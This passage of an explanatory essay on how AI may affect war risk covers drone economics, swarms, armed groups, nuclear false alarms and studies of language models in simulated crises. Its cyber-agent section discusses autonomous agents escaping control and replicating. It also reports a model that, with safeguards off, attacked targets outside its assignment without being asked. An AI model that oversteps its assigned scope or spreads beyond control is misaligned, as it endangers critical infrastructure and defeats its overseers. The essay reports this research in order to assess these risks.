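Restraint in the first round may not last. One drone team planned to send fighter jets with later drone flights, which would put pilots at risk in the next clash, and threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again. A rival that expects no retaliation may shoot down more drones, as Lin-Greenberg found in a separate wargame. Repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones to spare. All the players were American and nobody played Katunia, so the games show how one side might respond to a single attack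 but not how a whole crisis would end.

### Propaganda and hostility

A government can more easily choose not to respond to the loss of a drone if its public stays calm, but propaganda can make the public angry. AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but much of the wartime evidence is about how people use AI propaganda rather than its effects. For example, de Roucy-Rochegonde cites a July 2026 report that the jihadist group Boko Haram now uses AI systematically, including for propaganda. That use does not show whether anyone joined the group or fought harder as a result.

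The best-known wartime deepfake is a video of President Volodymyr Zelensky appearing to tell his troops to surrender, which hackers put on a Ukrainian news site in March 2022. The video was crude, Zelensky denied it almost at once, and Ukraine's army kept fighting. A more convincing video might be more effective, particularly if the real leader could not reply quickly.

Experiments have measured persuasion more directly. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues took articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3, an early language model, write new ones making the same claims. They tested both kinds on more than 8,000 Americans. About 24% agreed with the claims without reading an article, compared with 47% after reading the original propaganda and 44% after reading GPT-3's version.

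Even an old model could therefore persuade people nearly as well as professional propagandists. But Goldstein and colleagues measured agreement just after people had read one article, with no reply from the other side. In a war, people also hear from their own government, the enemy and their relatives at the front. The experiment also did not measure hatred or willingness to fight. An analyst can reasonably assume that AI lowers the cost of persuasion, but should be much less confident that it makes whole populations more hostile.

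### More wars or smaller wars

Critics of drones expect them to cause more wars, because a leader who risks few soldiers has less need for public consent. Lower expected losses also narrow the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war. Lin-Greenberg expects smaller wars, because fewer deaths mean less pressure to retaliate. Both predictions could be right, and in a talk reported in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he predicted more frequent but generally less intense conflicts.

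Whether drones lead to more large wars depends on whether they increase the number of clashes by more than they reduce the chance that each one escalates. In the earlier example, where a war had a 30% chance of growing tenfold at each step, 2.7% of clashes grew through three steps. If drones cut the chance of the first step to 10% but left the later steps at 30%, because people have died by then, only 0.9% of clashes would grow that far. If drones also tripled the number of clashes, there would be as many large wars as before, and a bigger increase would produce more.

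Machines might also deter some wars. During a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996, a Chinese official told the Americans that their conduct in Somalia, Haiti and Bosnia showed they lacked the will to fight. A country that could fight with fewer casualties would be harder to dismiss in this way. RAND modeled two major powers confronting each other over a third country and found that autonomous weapons could tempt America's rivals to attack. But the United States could counter this by using the technology to improve its own chances of winning and make its commitments more credible.

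Recent wars give little support to the hope that fighting with machines will save lives. Drones are used all along the front in Ukraine, yet that war had by far the most battle deaths of any in 2025. Machines there have mostly operated alongside soldiers, and Ukraine announced its first capture of a position by robots and drones alone only in April 2026. De Roucy-Rochegonde compares the bombing of crowded cities in Gaza, and to a lesser extent in Lebanon and Iran, to the raids on Dresden and Tokyo. The methods that protected the attacker's forces in these recent wars did not protect the people being bombed.

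With or without AI, leaders weigh the losses and risks they would face in a war. AI can reduce some of these, especially military deaths and the risk of mutiny. The change will be smaller for a dictator who could already ignore casualties than for an elected leader who could not. Walsh and Schulzke point out that drones reduce the losses and risks of war most against an enemy that can neither destroy them nor easily do harm in other ways. A major power could respond by attacking cities, ports and power stations, and a nuclear power could kill millions of civilians even if every soldier at the front were a robot. The prospect of such attacks should still restrain leaders who foresee them. But a government may enter a small clash because it expects few losses, and face the larger ones only after the fighting has spread.

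## Cheap autonomous weapons and who can use them

Cheap, accurate drones let more governments and armed groups attack from the air, and keep attacking for longer. An F-35, the most common modern American fighter jet, costs about $80 million, and its pilot needs years of training. Few governments can afford many F-35s, and rebel groups can't afford any.

### How autonomy lowers the cost of accuracy

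An aircraft without a crew needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, so it can be smaller and lighter. It also needs no training flights. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an account of a RAND study, explains that an air force could store autonomous aircraft for years and test them occasionally, much as it stores missiles.

Autonomy also makes a drone less dependent on its radio link. Most drones still have a human pilot, who loses control when the enemy jams the signal, although many Ukrainian drones can now fly the last several hundred metres alone. Suppose a drone costs $500 and, because of jamming, only one in five reaches its target. Each hit then costs $2,500. If $100 of extra hardware and software raises the share to three in five, each hit costs $1,000. More capable software could also let one person supervise many drones, so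 the supply of trained pilots would no longer limit the size of an attack.

Much of the saving from cheap drones comes from commercial technology rather than AI. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) pointed out that military drones, crewed aircraft, anti-tank weapons and artillery could already do the jobs that cheap drones do in Ukraine. The lower price lets armies stock far more of them and use them all along a front. Targeting software suits these drones well because copying it to another one costs almost nothing.

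### Lanchester's square law

Whether many cheap weapons beat a few good ones depends on how numbers and quality combine. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described this with two equations. Let A and B be the number of drones on each side. Each of A's drones destroys a enemy drones per hour, and each of B's destroys b. Then:

A's losses per hour = b x B

B's losses per hour = a x A

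It follows that (a x A²) - (b x B²) stays the same throughout the fight. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its number of drones, and the side with more strength wins. The number is squared because a side with twice as many drones fires twice as many shots, and its enemy has to divide its fire among twice as many targets.

For example, 300 cheap drones beat 100 better ones unless each of the better ones is at least nine times as effective. If they are only four times as effective, the cheap drones win with about 224 left. At exactly nine times, the two forces are equally strong, and *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) shows that they would wear each other down to nothing.

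The RAND study applies the law to the Me 262, a German jet fighter of the Second World War. It estimates that the jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D, a propeller plane, so P-51Ds could have matched it by outnumbering it three to one. The study suggests that a ninefold advantage is about the most any side can expect against a capable enemy.

AI could make large numbers of fighters affordable. According to ScienceBlog, China's crewed J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie, so three of the robots would cost about 64% as much as one J-20. If both sides spent the same amount, each J-20 would have to be about 22 times as effective as a robot for the two forces to be evenly matched.

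### Where the law fails

The cheaper swarm is certain to win only in the equations, although ScienceBlog claims that it wins "every time". The law assumes that every drone can reach every enemy drone, that each aims at one target and switches to another after destroying the first, and that neither side retreats or brings in reinforcements. These assumptions leave out a lot. American pilots, for example, often attacked Me 262s during takeoff or landing, when the jets were slow and their lethality in combat counted for little.

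*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies the square law only to direct fire. For hand-to-hand combat and indirect fire, it uses linear laws, in which strength is effectiveness multiplied by number, not by number squared. Under a linear law, the 100 better drones would need to be only three times as effective to match 300 cheap ones. The right law is not always obvious. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* uses the square law for the battles of the Somme and Verdun, although artillery firing at unseen targets did much of the killing there.

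The outcome also depends on whether the cheap drones attack together. Suppose the 300 cheap drones attack in three groups of 100, one after another, and the better drones are four times as effective. The better side defeats each group in turn and finishes with 50 drones, although it would have lost to all 300 at once. Cheap drones therefore need coordination, and jamming or slow communications could take away much of their advantage.

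Against air defences, the size of each wave can matter more than the total. The Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* pairs Lanchester's laws with Hughes's salvo equations, which describe ships that fire missiles in volleys. In a simple case where a base can shoot down 60 drones per wave, a single wave of 100 gets 40 drones through, but five waves of 50 get none through if the base can reload between them.

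*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports other thresholds from simulations. Defenders need about twice as many drones as the attackers' effective number, which accounts for each side's rate of fire and range. If the defenders' weapons have too short a range, the attackers' effective number rises by a factor of 10 to 100, so comparing only numbers and rates of fire would underestimate the attackers' strength.

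*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) estimates how many defenders are needed against a swarm of 50. When the attackers have the stronger weapons, two versions of the model give 52 and 65. When the defenders have them, the same two versions give 37 and 30. A third version gave misleadingly good results because defenders that had been destroyed still steered the attackers away. The versions differ only in their mathematics, and none of them accounts for weather, deception or faulty equipment.

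### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND study, compares quantity with quality, hiding with finding, central with local command, and cyberattack with cyber defence. It offers a framework and a preliminary assessment, so its conclusions are informed judgements rather than measurements.

They expect quantity to matter more relative to quality for some tasks, partly because of what the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls "precise mass", large numbers of cheap weapons accurate enough to replace costly missiles. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of the study, published under the same title, they still see important roles for the most advanced platforms.

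The researchers expect neither hiding nor finding to gain a permanent advantage. AI can quickly combine reports from many sensors, but it can also control decoys, fake radio traffic and the timing of movements. They call these deception systems "fog of war machines". They also argue that combining sensor data is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This supports their view less than it seems to, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy in most real ones, and a searcher often needs only a good guess. The better argument is that software can't analyse information it doesn't have. The contest also matters for nuclear forces, because submarines and mobile missiles depend on staying hidden.

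The study predicts that senior commanders would still set goals and local units would still choose how to reach them, rather than AI putting a single machine in charge of everything or letting each swarm decide for itself. Each level knows things that the other doesn't, so missing information would still cause friction even if every headquarters had excellent software.

The finding on cyberattacks is more hopeful. Attackers need to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, so defenders must protect all of it. If AI helps programmers write code with fewer flaws, defenders gain more than attackers. But the AI tools that guard a network would also become targets, and an intruder who took over one could gain access to everything it protects.

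Cheap weapons make it easier for a poor state or a rebel group to start fighting, but a rich enemy can buy them too. Under the square law, the advantage then goes to the side that can build more, which will often be the one with the larger economy. According to the study, militaries will also have to reorganise to benefit. An air force that insists on the best sensors for every drone, or refuses to lose any, will end up with a small and expensive fleet again.

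### The drone war in Ukraine

Ukraine has tested the economics of cheap weapons on a large scale. Its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, up from about 1.5 million in 2024. Pilots steer these drones using video from an onboard camera, and most of the drones are designed to carry explosives into their targets. But analysts at RUSI estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the pilot and the part of the front.

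Jamming is one reason, and the two armies have responded to it in several ways. Some drones guide themselves at the end of the flight. Others trail a thin optical cable that carries the signal, so radio jamming doesn't affect them. The cable needs no AI, which suggests that armies will use autonomy where it is cheaper or works better than the alternatives. But the cable limits where the drone can fly, and each drone still needs its own pilot. Swarms may eventually let one pilot control several drones. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports that AI-coordinated swarms from the Ukrainian company Swarmer have been in use at the front since spring 2024.

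Robots and drones captured a position in April 2026 without any Ukrainian soldier going there, but the machines may not have acted autonomously, since people could have controlled them from elsewhere. Taking one position is also weak evidence that machines can hold ground, clear buildings or guard prisoners.

The evidence for autonomous killing is less certain. In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, in a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. He has a commercial interest in the claim. A 2021 UN report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya without human control, but this earlier case is also in doubt. Such claims are hard to check because the same drone can often fly with or without a pilot, and the wreckage may look the same either way.

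Together, these reports suggest that full autonomy was possible by 2024 but still uncommon. Other armies are preparing to use more of it. The American Replicator programme, launched in 2023, aims to field thousands of autonomous systems. France plans to have a robotic combat unit by summer 2027, with about 15 ground robots and 60 aerial drones able to carry out missions on their own.

### Weaker states and armed groups

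ACLED, which records political violence around the world, reports in *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) that 469 armed groups had used drones in an attack at least once in the past five years. These groups operated drones in at least 17 countries during 2025, and 58 of them did so for the first time that year. De Roucy-Rochegonde writes that only ten armed groups had access to armed drones in 2010, but gives ACLED's five-year figure of 469 as the number that used them in attacks in 2025.

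The apparent rise from ten to 469 compares access in one year with use over five years. The two figures probably also come from different sources, since ACLED's review gives no figure for 2010 and its data have covered the whole world for only about six years. The 469 include gangs and cartels as well as insurgents, and a militia that dropped one grenade counts as much as an army that attacks daily.

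The number of groups adopting drones each year may even have fallen. If 58 groups were new in 2025, the other 411 must have started earlier. Spread over the previous four or five years, that is 80 to 100 new groups a year. Some of the 411 may have started before the five-year period, so the fall is uncertain, but the total alone doesn't show that the yearly number is rising.

Counts of attacks are more useful, and some have risen very fast. The Guardian (2026) reported that ACLED recorded one drone attack in Colombia in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. Colombia's defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333 for the same years, so both counts rose steeply. In Mexico, criminal groups have used drones in attacks in 17 of the 32 states since January 2021, according to Infobae's *Drones del narco atacaron en 17 estados de México* (2026). But cases there peaked in 2024, so attacks are not increasing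 everywhere. Colombian groups mostly attack the security forces, while Mexican cartels mostly attack communities in disputed territory.

Armed groups in Africa are learning to use drones. Larger military drones are still hard to operate. Turkey's TB2, for example, typically comes as a package of six aircraft with ground stations, and its crews need months of training. Even so, the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa’s Armed Conflicts* lists nine countries where armed groups have acquired and used military drones. Off-the-shelf models are much easier to get. JNIM, a jihadist group linked to al-Qaeda, carried out fewer than ten armed drone strikes in 2024 and about 80 in 2025, according to ACLED data cited in La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026).

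In April 2026, JNIM and Tuareg separatists jointly attacked Mali's army and its Russian partners. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes videos from the assault that look much like those from Ukraine, 5,000 km away. In one, a drone narrowly misses a jet and hits three men identified as Russians. CNN reported that about 15 Ukrainian drone specialists were working with the separatists, though in 2024 Ukraine had denied any involvement in Mali. La Nouvelle Tribune found no source that directly links JNIM to Ukrainian training, but JNIM and the separatists could have learned from each other.

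The governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have also acquired armed Turkish drones. Allen (2026) concludes in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* that easier access has nevertheless given armed groups an advantage, and that African governments will need several layers of defence. An army has to protect every base and convoy because a rebel group can choose where to attack.

So far, drones have spread to these groups more because of cheap electronics and smuggling than because of AI, since most of the groups seem to fly them by hand. Better autonomy would help them most where pilots are scarce or the army they are fighting has good jammers. None of these groups comes close to causing a catastrophic war alone. The greater danger is that a small war draws in great powers. Russians, for example, are already fighting in Mali.

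### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Some campaigners warn that swarms of small autonomous drones could kill on the scale of a nuclear bomb. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) examines whether such weapons could kill at least a million people across several regions of the world within a few years, and concludes that this is unlikely in the near future. If so, they are even less likely to cause the tens of millions of deaths that define a catastrophic war.

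The first reason for concern about autonomous weapons is their low cost. Anthony Aguirre argues that an anti-personnel drone could cost as little as $100. If half the drones each killed one person, and delivery doubled the cost, killing 100,000 people would cost about $40 million. That is less than the $48.5 million that Maas and colleagues give for one American Minuteman III missile with three warheads. On the same assumptions, killing ten million people would take 20 million drones and cost $4 billion, which many governments could afford.

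The practical obstacles are more serious. A very small drone has little power, range or room for explosives, and a larger one costs more and is harder to build in huge numbers. Attackers would have to launch millions of short-range drones from inside the target country or carry them close to their victims on many aircraft, ships or trucks. Terrorists would struggle to prepare this unnoticed. A state could hide more of the preparation, but if it wanted to destroy cities, it might already have better weapons. Swarms might match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but probably not modern thermonuclear weapons.

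Production is less of an obstacle now than when Maas and colleagues wrote. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Ukraine alone planned to buy more than 2,000 times that number in 2025, and the US Army wants to produce at least a million drones by 2028. Most of these drones are not autonomous, but the factories that make them could switch to autonomous ones fairly quickly.

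But the war in Ukraine also shows that a large stock of cheap drones doesn't automatically kill people in proportion to its size. The two armies have used millions of drones, and the war has killed far fewer than ten million people. This is only a rough test, because soldiers hide, disperse and jam the drones, while people in an unprepared city would not.

Two exceptions deserve more attention than they usually get. Drones could deliver chemical or biological weapons, and the number of deaths would then depend mainly on what they carried. A government could also use autonomous weapons against its own people. It would not have to get them across a border or past an enemy's air defences, it could kill over months instead of hours, and it would need fewer people willing to kill. Maas and colleagues mention repression and genocide only briefly, as cases for further research, but mass killings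 under dictators have some of the largest death tolls on record.

### Military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, discuss AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations without human control. They base their argument on the fact that copying a program costs almost nothing, while each additional drone costs about as much as the first. If operators lose control of a robot, it soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, so the result resembles an industrial accident. But a cyber agent could copy itself to computers in many countries, and defenders would have to find every copy before they could be sure it was gone.

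States might build such agents to coerce an enemy by threatening to cut off its electricity, fuel or water. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders. Dubber and Lazar expect competition to push governments to use these agents before testing them properly, and fear that one could then spread beyond its intended targets.

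They found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. AI tools could already help with each stage of a cyberattack, but agents were weakest at choosing and completing their final objective alone. Running one model across many distant machines would also be slow and might attract attention.

Tests since then suggest that the first of these limits has weakened. By May 2026, models were improving on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks faster than the trend since 2024. In September, The Next Web reported the institute's tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are evidence about how well models can be controlled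 as well as how skilled they are. But the attacks were simulated, and completing one doesn't show that a model could spread across the internet and survive there for months.

Dubber and Lazar also answer three objections. The first is that autonomous agents are too fragile. They reply that computer networks are much more orderly than battlefields. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms caused over $14 billion in damage in 2017 without being able to adapt. The second is that defenders would notice large models moving between computers. They reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations before anyone raised the alarm. The third is that a treaty would work, which they doubt because a cyber weapon, like a secret intrusion, loses its value once its owner reveals it.

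These replies make a damaging escape plausible, but they don't show that it would kill tens of millions of people. Dubber and Lazar use a definition of catastrophe that includes, at its lower end, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people. The 2017 worms did mainly financial harm. If an agent cut off power and water to 100 million people, one in ten would have to die for the toll to reach ten million. That would probably happen only if the outage was long and widespread and emergency help also failed. Dubber and Lazar recommend manual controls, separate networks and paper records, which make such a long outage less likely.

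RAND expects AI to strengthen cyber defence eventually. This is compatible with the warning, because new software may become safer while power stations and waterworks keep running old systems for decades, so the risk could rise before it falls.

An escaped agent could do more harm by starting a war than by cutting off services. If one country's agent shut down a rival's power grid, the rival would have to decide whether the attack was deliberate. The first country's government might truthfully say it had lost control of the agent, but the rival might not believe it, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same.

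## Decision speed and delegation to machines

A government whose power grid has just failed has to work out what happened before it can respond sensibly, and how well it does so depends partly on how much time it has. AI can do in seconds some of the work that takes officers hours. That could give leaders more time to think, or it could make the fighting start sooner.

### Who gets the saved time

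A government responds to a possible attack in four steps. Sensors detect something, staff assess what it is, a leader decides what to do, and the armed forces carry out the order. Suppose a missile will land 25 minutes after launch. If detection takes 2 minutes, assessment 10 and carrying out the order 6, the leader has 7 minutes to decide. Because the missile's flight time is fixed, software that cuts the assessment to 3 minutes would double the leader's time to 14 minutes.

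This is one of the more hopeful arguments reviewed in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons. The study also describes the opposite trend, in which hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles give the defender less warning. If warning time fell from 25 minutes to 15, the leader with the faster software would have only 4 minutes to decide, less than before either change.

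When a rival's speed sets the deadline, faster planning on both sides leaves leaders less time for diplomacy. Suppose two air forces face each other, and whichever attacks first will destroy much of the other on the ground. Each needs 12 hours to plan such an attack. If AI cuts this to 2 hours, each leader must prepare for an attack only 2 hours after the other decides to launch one, so both have 10 hours less for diplomacy. Neither can safely use the saved planning time to deliberate unless the other does too.

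Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, worries that leaders in a nuclear crisis could feel compelled to authorise responses before they fully understand the situation. She presents no measurements, but her argument is sound wherever attacking first brings a large advantage. A government that could survive an attack and still retaliate has much less reason to hurry, so the fear of losing nuclear forces matters a great deal.

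Automating the response step is also dangerous because two automated systems can react to each other before anyone intervenes. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a missile strike on a city would do permanent harm.

### A false alarm in numbers

Extra minutes are valuable mainly because they let a leader check whether an alarm is real. Suppose the chance of an attack at any one reading of a warning system is one in a million. The system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in one reading out of 10,000.

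In 100 million readings there would be about 100 attacks, and 99 of them would set off the alarm. There would also be about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,099 alarms would be real, so a leader who launched on every alarm would be wrong about 99% of the time, even though only about 1 in 10,000 readings produces a false alarm.

The general formula is:

chance of attack after an alarm = (p x d) / (p x d + (1 - p) x f)

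Here p is the chance of an attack before the alarm, d is the share of real attacks detected, and f is the rate of false alarms.

Now suppose a second sensor has the same error rates but works differently, such as a radar that checks a satellite's warning. It would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks and only about one of the 10,000 false alarms. If both sensors agree, an attack is about 99% likely. If the second sensor sees nothing, the chance falls to about one in 10,000. Either result is far more useful than the first alarm alone, but the leader has to wait for it.

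The second check helps this much only if the two sensors make mistakes independently. If half of the satellite's false alarms also fooled the radar, an attack would be only about 2% likely after both reported one. Even if only one in 100 did, the chance of an attack would be about 50%. Two AI systems could easily share errors if they were trained on the same data or used the same satellite feed.

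The leader's prior estimate of the chance of an attack matters just as much. In a severe crisis, that estimate might be one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. A single alarm would then make an attack about 91% likely, and a second sensor that detected nothing would lower this only to about 9%.

AI could help by making false alarms rarer. If it cut their rate to one in 100,000, a single alarm in quiet times would mean a 9% chance of attack instead of 1%. But engineers have almost no real data on nuclear attacks to train or test such a system on, so any error rate they quote is partly a guess.

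### Petrov's alarm

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. Schwartz and Horowitz write that if he had passed it on, the Soviet leaders might have ordered retaliation immediately. They might also have waited for more evidence, so nobody can say how close the world came to nuclear war.

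Petrov later said that the system showed only five missiles and that he expected a real first strike to involve far more. Ground radar had not confirmed the launch either. The low number gave him a second way to check the alarm, much as another sensor would have. Suppose only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while a false alarm could easily show that number. Seeing only five would then cut the chance of an attack in the earlier example from 1% to about 0.01%.

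A program that forwarded every alarm would have forwarded this one. A rule to distrust small attacks would have stopped it, but the designers would have had to think of that rule in advance, and an enemy who learned of it could exploit it by starting with five missiles.

Another Soviet computer program, VRYAN, added to the danger the same year. It estimated the risk of an American first strike, but officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to a scare over a NATO exercise called Able Archer, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces. Even without raising a false alarm itself, a program like this can do harm by leading leaders to expect an attack, which makes the next false alarm more convincing.

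### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models would judge such crises. Hardly anyone wants a model to launch nuclear weapons, but staffs may ask one for advice. A leader with only minutes to decide may have little else to rely on.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of the same model led eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, from three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral situation. All five showed some escalation, often sudden, and even the neutral situation tended to produce arms races. In rare cases a model used nuclear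 weapons. These models are now several generations old, so the experiment matters mostly for its design, which later researchers reused.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other. They led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first.

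Tactical (lower-yield) nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, respectively, but a rule that sometimes escalated nuclear-level actions further than the player intended turned them into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when it was losing.

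GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate rose from zero to 75%. The deadline meant that the model would lose unless it acted, but it did not reduce the time the model had to think. This is closer to a declining state's fear of the future than to the time pressure Petrov faced. The deadlines also belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

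The rules favoured escalation too. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, and a side could win the game by gaining enough territory. Payne also assigned the models roles, including a leader with a high tolerance for risk. He points out that the three models behaved very differently in the same roles. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show how much of the high overall rate came from the rules.

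### Why the rates differ so much

A much larger test found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real states in 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. It varied the state and the wording and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. The models recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

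Part of the contrast with Payne comes from what each study counted. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being to use nuclear weapons, about 47% of games would include at least one such choice. The rest of the gap probably reflects the rules of the game and how each move provoked the next. Differences between models cannot explain all of it, because GPT-5.2 took part in both studies.

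The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. A leader who saw one answer would not know whether the next run would contradict it. Asking again would help reveal this, but the answers would not be independent checks because they come from the same model. The fixed options did not include asking for more information, which would be the best choice in the false-alarm example.

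Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, since some states do threaten early nuclear use.

### Instructions, settings and inputs

Users can make models more cautious. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral version of the 2024 experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B. When they lowered its temperature (a setting that controls how random its answers are) from 1 to almost 0, the average escalation score fell by 48%. In a separate test, they left the temperature at 1 and told the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting. This cut the score by 57% and ended nuclear use, though the nations still became somewhat more aggressive over the 14 days.

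Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. They ran each version only ten times, and they did not measure how well the nations protected their interests, so a nation that gave in to every demand would have scored well. Wording can also make models escalate more. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, three of the eight models chose nuclear options significantly more often, by at most 8.3 percentage points. Frightened officials might write such sentences in a real crisis.

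Some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), as cited by Jensen and colleagues.

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) examined which facts make a model more likely to favour war. He gave GPT-4o mini 640 short descriptions of a possible military intervention, 100 times each, and asked for a score from 0 to 100, where 100 meant a definite invasion. The average score was about 35. High domestic support raised it by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. Each negative consequence, such as military deaths, civilian deaths or economic damage, typically lowered it by only 5 to 10 points. A closing window of opportunity usually made no significant difference, although fear of such a window has helped to cause real wars.

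Most other models he tried also gave the most weight to domestic support and victory, but their average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A government could get very different advice depending on which model it bought. The weight on victory is especially concerning because a staff that gave such a model its own overconfident forecast would get back advice that seemed to support the forecast.

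### Comparison with people and with states

Few experiments compare models with people. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis with no nuclear options. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* quotes their finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changed significantly with the scenario. Payne says the same work showed that models were significantly more aggressive than people, which is a stronger claim than the quoted wording. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

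People can also be aggressive in wargames. Schwartz and Horowitz describe wargames from 2023 in which officers, officials and academics played through a crisis. Some teams had secret access to the rival's nuclear command network, and many of them used it. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of such teams launched a nuclear attack.

No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so these players were probably readier to use them than real leaders would be. Nobody dies in a game, and players may want to see what happens. The 95% in Payne's tournament may be too high for the same reasons. Payne replies that the historical record is short and contains only crises that ended without nuclear use, so real leaders may be less restrained than it suggests. Both points are fair, and how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons remains very uncertain.

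Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable. If a model becomes much more aggressive as a deadline approaches, an armed force that plans to use it should test it with deadlines. But these experiments do not show how a state using the model would behave, since its officers, lawyers and allies could question the model's advice. Nor do they show how a model given different documents and instructions would respond.

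### Pledges of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, and the two that have not said so are Israel and North Korea.

A pledge that a human will make the decision still allows detection and assessment to be automated. A leader could keep the pledge even if software raised the alarm, classified it as real and drew up the options, leaving the leader 4 minutes to accept one.

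The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system shows how little information a human launch decision can rest on. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. A human still made the final decision, so the system might satisfy a loosely worded pledge of human control. But the officer would have known little beyond the sensor readings and the loss of contact with the leadership.

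Such a system could also make leaders more patient. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they would have less reason to launch on a first alarm. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an AI-based system of this kind because new weapons leave so little time to respond. But a fault in the system, or a hacker who got into it, could start the war it was meant to deter.

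Other governments would struggle to check whether a state was keeping its pledge, because the state could change its launch software as soon as an inspector left. Wider promises about military AI have a similar weakness. Garcia notes that a declaration on its responsible use, endorsed by more than 50 states, has no means of enforcement.

### Automated nuclear threats

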